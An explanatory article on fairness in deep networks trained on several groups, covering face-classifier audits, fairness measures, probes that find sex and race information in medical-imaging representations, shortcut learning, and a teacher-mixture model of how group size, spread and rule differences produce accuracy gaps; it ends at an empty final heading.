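# Fairness in deep networks trained on several sub-populations: how group information is learned with the task, and what changing the data can and cannot fix

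## Groups, representations and measures of fairness

Fairness in machine learning is the study of whether predictive systems make more mistakes about some groups of people than others, and whether their predictions depend on group membership when they should not. A group is the set of people in a dataset who share a value of a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex, race or age for which unequal treatment is a legal or ethical concern. Much of the recent work concerns deep networks, which are models with many layers of simple arithmetic whose numerical settings are learned from examples. A deep network also learns which features to use from these examples, rather than from a designer's list, so its features can include traces of sex or age.

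An influential early study, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested three commercial products that guess a person's sex from a photograph, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. About 80 per cent of the people in one existing public test set and 86 per cent in another had lighter skin, so Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, with roughly equal numbers of women and men, and of people with darker and lighter skin. Overall, the products classified 87.9 to 93.7 per cent of the faces correctly. Their error rates on lighter-skinned men were at most 0.8 per cent, but on darker-skinned women they were 20.8 per cent for Microsoft, 34.5 for Face++ and 34.7 for IBM. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the test set but accounted for at least 61 per cent of each product's errors.

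Image quality does not seem to explain the gap. The African portraits tended to be of lower quality, but the gap remained among the South African members alone, whose photographs were comparable to the European ones. In that group, all of Microsoft's errors were on darker-skinned women. The vendors did not disclose their training data, so the audit could measure the gap but not trace it to the make-up of a dataset.

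All three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit, and Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing*. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, and by half to 16.7 at IBM. Amazon's product, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31 per cent of darker-skinned women. Some classifiers still fail in some conditions. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026), a test on AI-generated faces, the classifier InsightFace recognised only 12.3 per cent of "unhappy" women from one image generator as women. These faces are not of real people, however, and part of the failure may come from the images rather than the classifier.

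Face recognition, the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person, has a longer test record, thanks mostly to the US standards agency NIST. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, the ten best systems in NIST's tests wrongly matched two different West Africans about 23 times as often, on average, as two different Eastern Europeans. Differences between countries in cameras and in the mislabelling of visa photographs may account for some of that ratio. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, found that the pattern continued in NIST's September 2026 results.

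The size of such a gap depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. If a system errs on 2 per cent of men and 4 per cent of women, and a new version halves both rates, the difference shrinks from two points to one while the ratio stays at two. Ratios are also unreliable when one of the rates is very low. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the algorithm that British police use to search custody photographs. At a match threshold of 0.8, searches for people who were not in the database produced false matches in 0.04 per cent of cases for white people, 5.5 per cent for Black people and 9.9 per cent for Black women. The ratio between the first two figures is above a hundred, but the test included only 3,914 such searches, so the white rate can reflect at most one or two false matches. The difference of more than five points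 is more reliable. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed all the false matches but made the algorithm miss 13 per cent of the Black people who were in the database, compared with 9 per cent of the white people and 2 per cent of the Asian people, so part of the disparity moved from false matches to missed ones.

### From input to prediction

Most examples from here on come from medical imaging, because hospitals record their patients' sex, age and often race. X is the input, such as a chest X-ray; Y is the outcome, which is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not; and A is the patient's group. *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) divides a network into two functions. The feature extractor g, which consists of every layer but the last, turns the image into a representation Z = g(X), typically a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers.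 The last layer, h, turns that list into a risk score R = h(Z) between 0 and 1. A threshold τ converts the score into a decision Ŷ, which is 1 ("ill") if R is at least τ and 0 ("well") otherwise.

Neither function receives A, but information about the group can still reach Z through the image. Parikh and colleagues say a representation encodes the group if someone can predict A from Z better than by chance. The usual check is to freeze the network and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict A from Z. A successful probe shows that Z contains the information, but not that h uses it. Whether Z encodes the group depends on who is in the test data as well as on the network.

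### What ordinary training minimises

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients in two groups. A group's base rate, which doctors call prevalence, is the share of its members who have the outcome, here an illness. Group 1 has 800 patients and a base rate of 10 per cent, so 80 are ill. Group 2 has 200 patients and a base rate of 30 per cent, so 60 are ill, making 140 in all.

Ordinary training looks for the settings of g and h that make the average loss over all n patients as small as possible:

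L = (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

Here ℓ is a penalty that grows as the score for patient i moves away from the true label. Papers call the procedure empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. The formula contains no A, but sorting the patients by group turns the same sum into

L = 0.8 L₁ + 0.2 L₂

where L₁ and L₂ are the average losses within the two groups. Each group counts in proportion to its size. Imagine an adjustment to the network that lowers the loss in group 1 by 0.01 and raises it in group 2 by 0.03. The overall loss changes by −0.008 + 0.006 = −0.002, which is an improvement, so training favours the adjustment even though it costs each patient in group 2 three times what it gains each patient in group 1. The weighting does harm only where the groups' interests conflict in this way. If one setting of the network suits everybody, it makes no difference to the best solution that one group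 is four times as large.

The example also shows why group information can help a disease detector. Before anyone looks at an X-ray, the best single estimate of a patient's risk is 14 per cent. Knowing the patient's group changes the estimate to 10 or 30 per cent. Giving everyone a score of 0.14 produces an average squared error of 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.120, while giving each patient their group's base rate produces 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.21 = 0.114, which is about 5 per cent lower. Group information can still help once the X-ray is available because real images are often ambiguous, but it would add nothing if the image showed clearly whether the patient had the disease.

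The diagnosis also helps predict the group. Group 2 contributes 60 of the 140 ill patients, or 43 per cent, but only 140 of the 860 well patients, or 16 per cent. Even a representation that contained only the correct diagnosis would therefore allow a better-than-chance guess at the group. Parikh and colleagues argue from this that any accurate model must encode some group information when base rates differ.

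### How the data can differ between groups

The two groups in the example differ in size and in base rate, which are easy to confuse because both are called imbalance. A network trained on few examples from a group may never learn features that distinguish the group's members from one another, and NIST, in its *FRTE Demographics* pages, lists such under-representation as one possible source of false matches between faces. Adding patients to group 2 until it has 800 would remove the difference in size but leave the base rates at 10 and 30 per cent.

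A difference in base rate may be biological, as with breast cancer, which affects many women and very few men. It may also come from unequal access to care, the example in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025), or from the way a particular hospital gathers its patients. The origin matters when the model is used outside the hospital. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) explains that ordinary training on a difference found only in the training data gives wrong risk estimates elsewhere, with too many diagnoses in one group or too few in another. If group 2's 30 per cent reflected only local referral habits, a network that had learned it would overstate the risk for similar patients in the next town.

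The same outcome can also look different from one group to another. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) describes a group whose members are diagnosed later, so their X-rays show the same disease at a more advanced stage. Even if the two groups had equal numbers and equal base rates, a network that had learned the early signs from one group would still receive unfamiliar images from the other. Differences in how people take the pictures have a similar effect. The Federation of American Scientists describes a face dataset with equal numbers of Caucasian, Indian, Asian and African faces in which the Indian and Asian faces consistently filled more of the frame.

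Last, the recorded labels may contain more errors for one group, or errors that lean in a different direction, which the literature calls label bias. Many medical datasets get their labels from software that reads radiologists' reports, and the *Primer* gives the hypothetical example of software that is more accurate on reports in one language than in another. This difference is the hardest to notice from the dataset alone, because the same recorded labels are usually used both to train the network and to test it.

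In the notation above, the first three are differences in P(A), in P(Y | A) and in P(X | Y, A), and the last is a difference in how the recorded Y relates to the true Y. A table of counts shows the first two. Telling a difference in appearance from a difference in labelling requires knowledge from outside the data about how the hospital made its images and diagnoses. According to the *Primer*, every method for reducing bias, and every measure of it, rests on assumptions about what caused the differences and which of them should stay.

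### Measures of fairness

*A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks* (Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) reviews 415 papers and finds that many confuse two kinds of bias. The first is that a model performs worse for some groups, as in Gender Shades. The second is that its predictions vary with the group, as when a bank's model approves more loans for men. Only the first requires the true labels to check.

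The simplest measure of uneven performance is the accuracy gap, the difference between the groups' shares of correct predictions:

| P(Ŷ = Y | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = Y | A = 2) |

The gap in accuracy between groups can mislead when base rates differ. A model that labels all 1,000 patients healthy is right for 90 per cent of group 1 and 70 per cent of group 2, a gap of 20 points, even though it makes the same prediction for everyone.

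Demographic parity asks for positive predictions at the same rate in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 2)

The useless model passes, with a rate of zero in both. Equalized odds brings in the true labels. It requires the same true-positive rate, the share of ill patients whom the model flags, and the same false-positive rate, the share of well patients whom it flags by mistake:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 2), for y = 0 and y = 1

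A model with some predictive value might flag 80 per cent of ill people and 10 per cent of healthy people in each group.

| | Ill patients flagged | Well patients flagged | Share of group flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (800 patients) | 64 of 80 | 72 of 720 | 17% | 89% |
| Group 2 (200 patients) | 48 of 60 | 14 of 140 | 31% | 87% |

Equalized odds holds exactly. Demographic parity fails by 14 points because illness is more common in group 2, and there is a small accuracy gap even though both error rates are the same across groups.

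Calibration by group concerns the score R before any threshold. A score of 30 per cent should mean that 30 per cent of the patients who receive it are ill, whichever group they belong to. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto give it as

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r

Giving every patient a score of 14 per cent fails calibration by group, because the true frequencies in the two groups are 10 and 30 per cent. Giving each patient the base rate of their group passes, even though it doesn't distinguish ill patients from well ones within a group. When base rates differ, no informative model can satisfy demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration by group at once.

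Medical papers most often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen well one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(R⁺ > R⁻) + ½ P(R⁺ = R⁻)

where R⁺ is the ill patient's score and R⁻ the well patient's. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The score that consists only of the group's base rate reaches 0.63 over all 1,000 patients, and exactly 0.5 within either group. An overall AUROC can thus gain from group membership alone, which is a reason to compute it for each group separately. Even then, two groups with the same AUROC can have very different true-positive rates at a shared threshold, if the scores of one group run lower than those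 of the other.

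## How group information gets into a network trained for another task

To probe a disease detector for its patients' sex, a researcher runs the frozen network on images of people who played no part in its training, and stores each person's representation z next to their recorded sex. Some of these pairs go into training the probe, which is usually a logistic regression:

P(A = 2 | z) = σ(w·z + b)

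Here w·z is the sum of the numbers in z, each multiplied by its own weight, b is a constant, and σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. The researcher tests the probe on the remaining people and reports its AUROC for predicting membership of group 2 instead of illness.

The probe's data has to come from patients the network was not trained on, because a large network can partly memorise its training patients, and memorised patients may have unusual representations. All the images of one patient also have to be on the same side of the probe's train/test split. Otherwise the probe can predict a test patient's sex by recognising a ribcage from its own training images.

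A low score from a single linear probe, such as a logistic regression, is weak evidence that group information is absent, because the probe finds only information that a weighted sum can pick out. Suppose z has two entries, which always have the same sign in group 1 and opposite signs in group 2. A weighted sum may do no better than chance on such data, although a decision tree that checks both signs classifies everyone correctly. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), an audit of chest X-ray models, nonlinear probes still recovered some demographic information after a method called LEACE had removed everything a linear probe could find. Parikh and colleagues therefore train five probes on each representation (a logistic regression, a set of decision trees and three small neural networks) and report the best result.

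### Controls for a probe

A high score needs checking too, because it can have several causes besides the training for disease. One check is to probe an untrained copy of the network, with random settings. Random layers pass on much of what is in an image, in scrambled form, so a probe may still do well on them. Researchers can attribute to training only the difference between the trained and untrained networks' scores.

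As another check, *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* compares chest X-ray encoders with DINOv2, a model trained on general images, but describes DINOv2 as only a partial control. An X-ray encoder and a general image model usually differ in more than the subject of their training images. The paper's main X-ray model, RAD-DINO, was also trained on images from CheXpert, the Stanford collection of chest X-rays on which the paper then tested it, so its results there are an upper limit for models of its kind.

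A probe's score also depends on the make-up of the test group. If the women in a dataset are older than the men, or more of them are ill, a probe for sex can score well by picking up age or illness instead. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026), a study of models for eye photographs and chest X-rays, deals with this by matching on sex and on age to within two years. It found matches for all 316 glaucoma eyes in one dataset and for 79 of the 87 in another. In a matched sample, illness is equally common in both sexes, so a probe can't use it to predict sex. The study also has a version in which each patient receives the sex and age of another, randomly chosen patient. Any effect that remains in this version has nothing to do with sex or age.

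### Race and sex in medical images

No probe of Z can predict the group better than the best possible classifier of the image, since the network computes Z from the image alone. That upper limit is very high. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, CT scans and mammograms. Their three chest X-ray collections, MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and one from Emory University, contained about 680,000 images from about 209,000 patients. Radiologists had generally assumed that nobody could tell a patient's race from such images.

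On new patients from the same collection, the networks separated Black patients from the others with AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99. On a collection from a different hospital, the AUROCs were 0.96 to 0.98, and the lowest for any racial group was 0.91, for Asian patients at Emory. The AUROC reached 0.96 on chest CT and was 0.81 on mammograms. The results across hospitals matter most, because a network that had learned only one radiology department's practices would have failed on images from another.

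Gichoya and colleagues then checked whether the networks were inferring race from something ordinary, such as body weight. If so, weight alone should predict race about as well as the images do.

| What the classifier had to go on | AUROC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index alone (CheXpert) | 0.55 |
| Diagnostic labels alone (MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert) | 0.61, 0.57 |
| Breast density and age (Emory mammograms) | 0.61 |
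| Age, sex, disease and body build together (Emory) | 0.65 |
| Images of patients with no recorded disease (MIMIC-CXR) | 0.94 |
| Images with the brightest tissue, mostly bone, clipped (MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert) | 0.96, 0.94 |

None of these comes close to explaining the result, though clipping may have left some bone visible. However, a network trained on a version of MIMIC-CXR with equal disease frequencies across races reached only 0.75. Balancing the data this way leaves less of it for training, which may explain the drop, but this is the one experiment in the series where disease might matter more than the table suggests.

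Gichoya and colleagues also could not find the information in any one part of the image. A ninth of an X-ray was usually enough to predict race almost as well as the whole. The networks reached AUROCs above 0.95 on images with at least 160 × 160 pixels, and did better than chance even at 4 × 4 pixels. They still performed well when the researchers filtered out everything but the finest texture, which left images that none of the researchers, including the radiologists, could recognize as X-rays. The researchers concluded that blurring, cropping or masking the inputs is unlikely to prevent a network from recognizing race.

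Causes they did not measure remain possible. They got similar results from models trained on images from a single machine or a single hospital, which is evidence against differences in equipment as the cause. But William Lotter later found, in work cited by Parikh and colleagues, that the settings used to take and process chest X-rays influence how well AI recognises race. The labels are also coarse, covering only Asian, Black and white patients. The study left out Hispanic patients because the hospitals recorded them differently.

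These networks were trained to predict race, so the experiments show what is in the images, not what a disease detector keeps. Gichoya and colleagues write in their discussion that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" in ways that harm some groups, but none of their experiments tested this. An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues came closer to a probe by adjusting only the final layers of networks trained on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, using 1,296 X-rays from another hospital. The AUROC for predicting race was 0.66, with a confidence interval from 0.54 to 0.79. Gichoya and colleagues suspect that reusing networks trained on other data lowered the score. If they are right, features learned for one purpose may hold much less information about race than the images do, although the estimate is rough because there were so few patients.

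Disease detectors provide direct evidence that networks trained for another task learn information about sex. Parikh and colleagues trained ordinary networks on CheXpert, some to detect fluid in the lungs and others to detect an enlarged heart. In both cases, probes predicted the patients' sex from Z with an AUROC of 0.98. The researchers had first removed half of the ill women from the data, which made illness a better clue to sex than it normally is, but the arithmetic of the running example shows that this can explain little of the 0.98.

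### Group information that comes with the diagnosis

Recall the hospital with a base rate of 10 per cent in group 1 and 30 per cent in group 2, and imagine a perfect detector whose representation is a single number, 1 for ill and 0 for well. Draw one patient from each group at random. The patient from group 2 has the higher number if they are ill and the other is well, which happens with probability 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27. The numbers tie if both are ill (0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03) or both are well (0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63). Ties count half, so

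AUROC = 0.27 + ½ (0.03 + 0.63) = 0.60

The same steps with any two base rates π₁ and π₂ give

AUROC = 0.5 + (π₂ − π₁)/2

The probe's 0.60 involves no shortcut, and the only way to bring it down to 0.5 would be to make the diagnosis worse.

By the same formula, the diagnosis alone could produce a score of 0.98 only if the base rates in the two sexes differed by 96 percentage points, with nearly all the patients of one sex ill and nearly all those of the other well. Parikh and colleagues checked this more directly by running the probe separately among patients with the same label. The diagnosis is constant within a label, so a representation that held only the diagnosis would score 0.5. The chest X-ray networks still scored 0.98, so nearly all of what the probe finds must come from something other than the difference in base rates.

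Their results on tabular data show the same pattern, with smaller numbers. In COMPAS, a dataset of records on American criminal defendants, the probe reached 0.68 when Parikh and colleagues widened the difference in base rates by deleting cases, and 0.64 when they removed the difference.

However, a within-label score above 0.5 does not prove that the network encodes the group separately from the disease. The label "ill" covers mild and severe cases, and a good detector will usually represent severity. Suppose 20 per cent of the ill patients in group 1 have severe disease, compared with 60 per cent in group 2, because doctors diagnose group 2 later. Severity alone then gives a probe a score of 0.5 + (0.60 − 0.20)/2 = 0.70 among the ill. But severity seems unlikely to explain the score of 0.98 among patients who don't have the disease, and Parikh and colleagues conclude that all the ordinarily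 trained models in their experiments encoded group membership more strongly than accurate prediction required.

### Markers that lower the loss

Some of the excess can come from training itself. Suppose one entry of Z, call it m, happens to respond to the group, with m = 1 for patients in group 2 and m = 0 for those in group 1. In an X-ray it might start as a weak response to the outline of the breasts. Suppose also that training has only just begun, and the network gives every patient a risk of 0.14. With the usual loss for yes-or-no outcomes, the slope of the loss with respect to the weight v that the last layer gives to m is the average of (R − Y)m over all patients:

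∂L/∂v = (1/1000) × (200 × 0.14 − 60) = −0.032

The slope is negative, so a larger v lowers the loss, and the next training step increases v. Once v is above zero, the slope also passes back to g. The earlier layers now reduce the loss by giving m a higher value in patients who are ill. Since illness is more common in group 2, making m a better detector of group 2 also lowers the loss. A faint response to group 2 can therefore become a clear one, even though no formula in the process includes the group.

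The pressure lasts only while R and Y differ. If the network finds features that determine the diagnosis in every patient, R − Y goes to zero and m can no longer improve the predictions. The slope at the start would also be zero if the base rates were equal. A marker could still be useful, though, because it can change what other features mean. The same heart width may be normal in a large man but enlarged in a small woman, so a network that can tell the two apart will make fewer mistakes about both.

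This is difficult to observe in real X-rays because nobody knows all the markers. Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, avoided the problem by using simulated brains. They deformed a standard three-dimensional brain scan to produce 2,002 different versions. They gave half of these a "disease", a slight deformation of the left insular cortex, a fold of tissue deep in the side of the brain. They gave some a second deformation elsewhere, as the marker of an artificial group. Seventy per cent of the ill brains and 30 per cent of the healthy ones belonged to this group, so guessing the diagnosis from the marker alone would be right 70 per cent of the time.

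Stanley and colleagues trained the same network on three versions of the same brains: one without the marker, one with the marker right beside the diseased region, and one with it in the opposite hemisphere. They used the same five random starting points for each version, so any differences in the results came from the marker.

Without the marker, the network was right in 84.8 per cent of cases. With the marker nearby, it was right in 87.7 per cent, and with the marker far away, in 86.8 per cent. The marker improved the average result, which is why the network learns to use it in ordinary training. But it made results worse for ill patients outside the artificial group. With the marker nearby, the network detected 94 per cent of the ill brains that carried it and only 74 per cent of those that did not.

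The nearby marker seemed to have a larger effect than the distant one. Compared with the version without a marker, the nearby marker widened the difference in true-positive rates between the groups by 22 percentage points, and the distant one by 17. The difference in false-positive rates widened by 20 and 12 points, respectively. Stanley and colleagues suggest that the network may have relied less on the distant marker. One possible reason is that filters which respond to the diseased region also cover the area next to it, so a single feature can detect both the disease and the nearby marker. But the experiment included only one nearby and one distant location, and the two regions differ in shape as well as distance, so this is only weak evidence that distance matters. The false-positive result for the distant marker also varied a good deal between starting points, with a standard deviation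 of 6 points.

*Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* raises the same possibility for real patients. The disease was a narrowing of the leg arteries, imaged with photoacoustic tomography, which uses light and sound to picture blood and tissue. Networks could predict a patient's sex from images of the calf, and could still do so in a second dataset that included body parts absent from the training data. The study proposes that sex and the disease affect some of the same image features. If so, a network that learns to detect the disease will also learn something about sex, even when sex does not help it detect the disease.

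### General-purpose features that training leaves alone

Z can also contain group information that never helped with the task. A yes-or-no diagnosis needs only one number, and Z often has hundreds or thousands. If the last layer gives an entry of Z a weight of zero, the slope of the loss with respect to that entry is also zero, so the loss does not push training to strengthen or remove it. Whatever the entry contained about sex, age or race at the start will largely stay there.

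Most medical networks start with a lot of group information because developers seldom train them from scratch. They take an encoder already trained on a large collection of images and either use it as it is or adjust part of it. An encoder meant for many tasks has to describe bodies in general, and bodies differ by sex and age. *Shortcut or Overlap?*, for example, reports an experiment with RETFound, a model for images of the eye, in which the last four of its 24 blocks were adjusted along with a new final layer, and the other 20 were frozen.

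*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (August 2026) gives an idea of how much group information an encoder carries before any training. The study built classifiers for 13 chest X-ray findings on each of 23 encoders, 22 that it had pretrained in various ways and one with random weights. On the random encoder, all 13 classifiers had false-positive rates that differed significantly by race, with a median difference of 9.3 percentage points. The median was 8.9 points after pretraining on the natural mix of patients, 10.2 after pretraining on radiologists' reports that stated each patient's race, sex and age, and 9.2 after pretraining on reports without those details.

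The study measured errors and did not run a probe, but the errors imply that Z contains information about race. A classifier's decisions depend only on Z, so if it flags healthy patients of one race more often than healthy patients of another, Z must differ between the two groups. By the formula above, a difference of 9.3 points in the share flagged gives an AUROC of about 0.55 for race from the decision alone, and a probe with access to all of Z could do at least as well. Part of this difference may reflect other illnesses, since a patient without one finding can have several of the remaining twelve. Even so, an untrained encoder already contains some group information, so not all the group information in a finished network should be attributed to the training data.

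Group information can also be present in features designed by experts, such as measurements of a tumour's texture and shape. Researchers used these before networks learned their own features, and many still do. *An Investigation into Race Bias in Random Forest Models* found that such measurements from breast MRI scans contained enough information to identify patients' race, though it notes that other differences between the patients could explain some of this. It does not show whether expert-designed features contain less of this information than learned ones.

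Results across Parikh and colleagues' datasets suggest that the richness of the input matters more than the type of model. The best probe for sex reached 0.63 on a table of Taiwanese credit-card customers and 0.98 on chest X-rays. A chest X-ray shows anatomy that differs by sex, while a few columns about bills and payments contain little information about it.

### Where the information sits in an image network

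*Where, why, and how is bias learned in medical image analysis models?* (2024) probed the representation after each layer of a deep network. It was a follow-up study by the Calgary group that built the synthetic brains, and this time some markers changed the shape of a brain region while others changed its brightness. The network encoded the markers from its early layers to its late ones, so the group information did not enter at any single layer where an engineer might remove it.

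The strength of the encoding was also a poor guide to its effect, since some strongly encoded markers did not become shortcuts for the disease. When the images contained both brightness and shape markers, brightness influenced the network's shortcuts more, probably because a change in brightness is visible in any small patch of the affected region, while detecting a change in shape requires comparing positions further apart.

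*Revealing and Reducing Morphological Biases Using Implicit Neural Representations* found that features from two ready-made encoders, CLIP and BiomedCLIP, did not capture shape-based biases in brain scans well enough to detect them. CLIP is a general model trained on pictures with captions, and BiomedCLIP is its medical counterpart. Features that describe how one brain has to deform to fit another worked better. An audit that probes only general-purpose features could therefore miss a group difference in organ size, which is common between the sexes.

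The depth at which a shortcut appears in a network depends on how it is spread over the image. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) trained two copies of ResNet-18, a standard network with 18 layers, on X-rays from CheXpert. One copy was trained on the original images, and the other on images with an artificial clue added whenever the patient had the disease. The study then used probes at successive layers to predict the disease and compared how confident the predictions were. Diagnosis from real signs is difficult, so unusually high confidence is a sign of the clue.

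The probes were already extremely overconfident at the earliest layers when the clue was faint noise over the whole image, but did not become very overconfident until the later layers when it was confined to one place. These probes predicted disease, not demographic group, and a clue that is right every time is far stronger than sex or race. Still, Gichoya and colleagues found that race is in the fine texture of X-rays and in nearly every part of them, so if diffuse clues generally appear early, information about race is probably available to a network from its first few layers on.

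People usually can't check this by eye. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, note that networks can tell sex and race from brain scans, while clinicians can't reliably name a feature that reveals either. They instead divide the images into regions, rank the regions by how much they matter to a network that predicts sex, and compare that ranking with a disease detector's. The method can distinguish clues in one place from clues that are spread out. Overlap between the rankings is only a correlation, though, since predicting sex and detecting disease may depend on the same region for separate reasons.

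### Directions, and the case of language models

A linear probe can identify which layers contain group information and where in a layer it lies. The probe's weights w define a direction in the space of representations, and the representations of people in group 2 tend to lie further along it than those of people in group 1. A simpler way to find such a direction is to average the representations of each group and subtract one average from the other. *Shortcut or Overlap?* does this for sex and for being 60 or older. The two directions can overlap because the older patients in a dataset may include more women, so the study makes the directions perpendicular before using them.

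The same methods apply to language models, but encoding the group helps these models more with their training task. They are trained to predict the next word, which is often a pronoun. In an invented set of texts, sentences about people called Maria continue with "her" 95 per cent of the time and "his" otherwise. For David the figures are reversed, and both names are equally common. A model that ignores gender does best by giving each pronoun a probability of one half, for an average loss of ln 2 = 0.69. A model that tracks gender can reduce the loss to 0.20. In the hospital example, knowing the group improved the average squared error by only about 5 per cent. Because gender is part of a language model's task, it should be easy to find in Z.

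A researcher also has more places to look in a language model, because it computes a representation for every word at every layer. The researcher might feed it pairs of sentences that differ only in "he" and "she" and average the differences between their representations. The resulting direction may only separate the two pronouns. To show that it represents gender, the researcher has to test it on sentences with names, or words such as "aunt", that were not in the original pairs. Race is harder, since it seldom appears in a sentence as a single word, and the names that suggest it may also suggest age, class or nationality.

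Stereotypes can get into a language model without any such direction. The old n-gram models counted how often each word followed the few words before it. If "she" usually follows "the nurse said that" in the training text, an n-gram model will repeat the pattern, although it has no representation to probe and learns nothing about gender that extends to other words. In *From n-gram to Attention*, Kabir, Tahsin and Ananiadou use the known relation between n-gram models and transformers, the design behind current language models, to separate the data's contribution to bias from the architecture's. They note that most research has focused on data quality and paid much less attention to model design or the period the texts come from.

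## Why one model fits some groups better than others

A network can encode sex or race and still be equally accurate for every group, so the encoding alone does not explain gaps in accuracy. Real groups of patients differ in size, base rate, appearance and label quality at once, which makes it hard to trace a gap to one cause. Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues (2022), in *Bias-inducing geometries*, therefore built artificial data in which they could change each difference separately, and calculated how accurate a simple classifier would be for each group.

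### Two groups and one linear rule

The teacher-mixture model represents each person as a list of d measurements and each group as a Gaussian cloud, a round cluster that is densest in the middle. The clouds overlap but have different centres. A linear rule, the "teacher", determines each person's true label. It multiplies each measurement by a fixed weight, adds up the results and returns "yes" if the total is above a threshold. Each group can have its own teacher. A single linear classifier, the "student", then learns from labelled members of both groups through ordinary training with a penalty on large weights.

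| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Relative size, ρ | The share of the training examples that come from the smaller group |
| Spread, Δ₁ and Δ₂ | How much the members of each group differ from one another |
| Label frequency, b₁ and b₂ | The thresholds of the true rules, which help set how many people in each group have a positive label |
| Group-label correlation, m₁ and m₂ | How far a person's cloud predicts their label |
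| Rule similarity, q | 1 if both groups' rules use the same weights, 0 if the weights are unrelated |
| Dataset size, α | The number of training examples per measurement, n/d |

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues illustrate the model with drug trials, which for a long time included few women, often on the grounds that women's responses vary more. In the model's terms, women had a small ρ and a large Δ.

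When the numbers of people and measurements both grow large in a fixed ratio, chance variation averages out, and each group's accuracy follows from a short system of equations. The derivation uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, but simulations agree with the results. The measure of bias is one group's accuracy divided by the other's. A value below 0.8 counts as serious bias, by analogy with a rule of thumb that US regulators apply to hiring.

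In a simplified case, the groups have different rules, but both clouds have the same centre and spread, and half the people in each group have a positive label. If the similarity of the rules is 0.8, they are 37 degrees apart and disagree about 20.5 per cent of people. A logistic regression with plenty of data learns an average of the two rules, weighted by group size. With 800 people in group 1 and 200 in group 2, it misclassifies 4.0 per cent of group 1 and 16.5 per cent of group 2. With equal sizes, it misclassifies 10.2 per cent of each. Balancing closes the gap but more than doubles the error in group 1, because no single linear rule is right for both groups.

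In the full model, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues likewise found serious bias when the groups' rules were dissimilar and one group was small. A weaker correlation between group and label narrowed the gap. When the groups were equal in size and spread, the student was equally accurate for both, even if their rules differed.

A gap can also appear when the same rule is correct for both groups. With a group-label correlation of 0.5 and a spread of 0.5, the model's formulas give a positive label to 76 per cent of the smaller group and 24 per cent of the larger one. If the smaller group makes up a tenth of the data, a student that has seen very few examples may have learned little except that most labels are negative. If it answers "no" for everyone, it will be correct for about 76 per cent of the larger group and 24 per cent of the smaller. With more data, the gap shrinks because the student gets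 closer to the true rule, which works for both groups. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues also found serious bias when the groups had identical rules, and more of it when data was scarce. Making the groups the same size removed the gap in this case too.

Once the spreads differed, equal group sizes were no longer enough for the model to fit both groups equally well. With the correlation still at 0.5, a group with a spread of 0.25 lies mostly on one side of the boundary, and 84 per cent of its members have the same label, compared with 69 per cent in a group with a spread of 1. A student that predicted labels from group membership alone would therefore do much better on the compact group. It would have to learn the rest of the rule to do well on the wider one.

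In some of the calculations, a compact group that supplied only 10 per cent of the examples got more accurate predictions than the majority. This implies that the drug trials may have needed more women than men, rather than equal numbers. These gaps come from limited data, however. The calculations on spread assume half as many examples as measurements, and with unlimited examples the student could recover the shared rule exactly.

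### Splitting the data by group

In the teacher-mixture model, the smaller group usually does worse with its own classifier than with a shared one, even though the shared one has to compromise between the groups. If the smaller group supplies 10 per cent of the data, its own classifier has to learn the same number of weights from a tenth of the examples. When the two groups' rules are similar, the larger group's examples contain most of the information required to learn the smaller group's rule, but a separate classifier doesn't use them. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues call the benefit of sharing examples positive transfer. At intermediate dataset sizes, even the larger group did better with joint training.

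Training one student on both groups does not always help. If the groups' rules are very different, learning from the larger group's examples makes the student worse at classifying the smaller group. If the whole dataset is very small, the joint student overfits, which hurts the smaller group more. If the dataset is very large, the larger group gains nothing from sharing. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues suggest a compromise in which two classifiers train side by side, with a penalty for growing too different from each other.

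They also compared the model with results on photographs from CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity portraits. They passed a sample of the portraits through a ready-made image network and trained a classifier to recognise wavy hair, grouping the portraits by whether the person wore lipstick. When they varied the mix of the two groups, the group with fewer photographs had the higher error, as in the model.

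### Measuring what joint training adds

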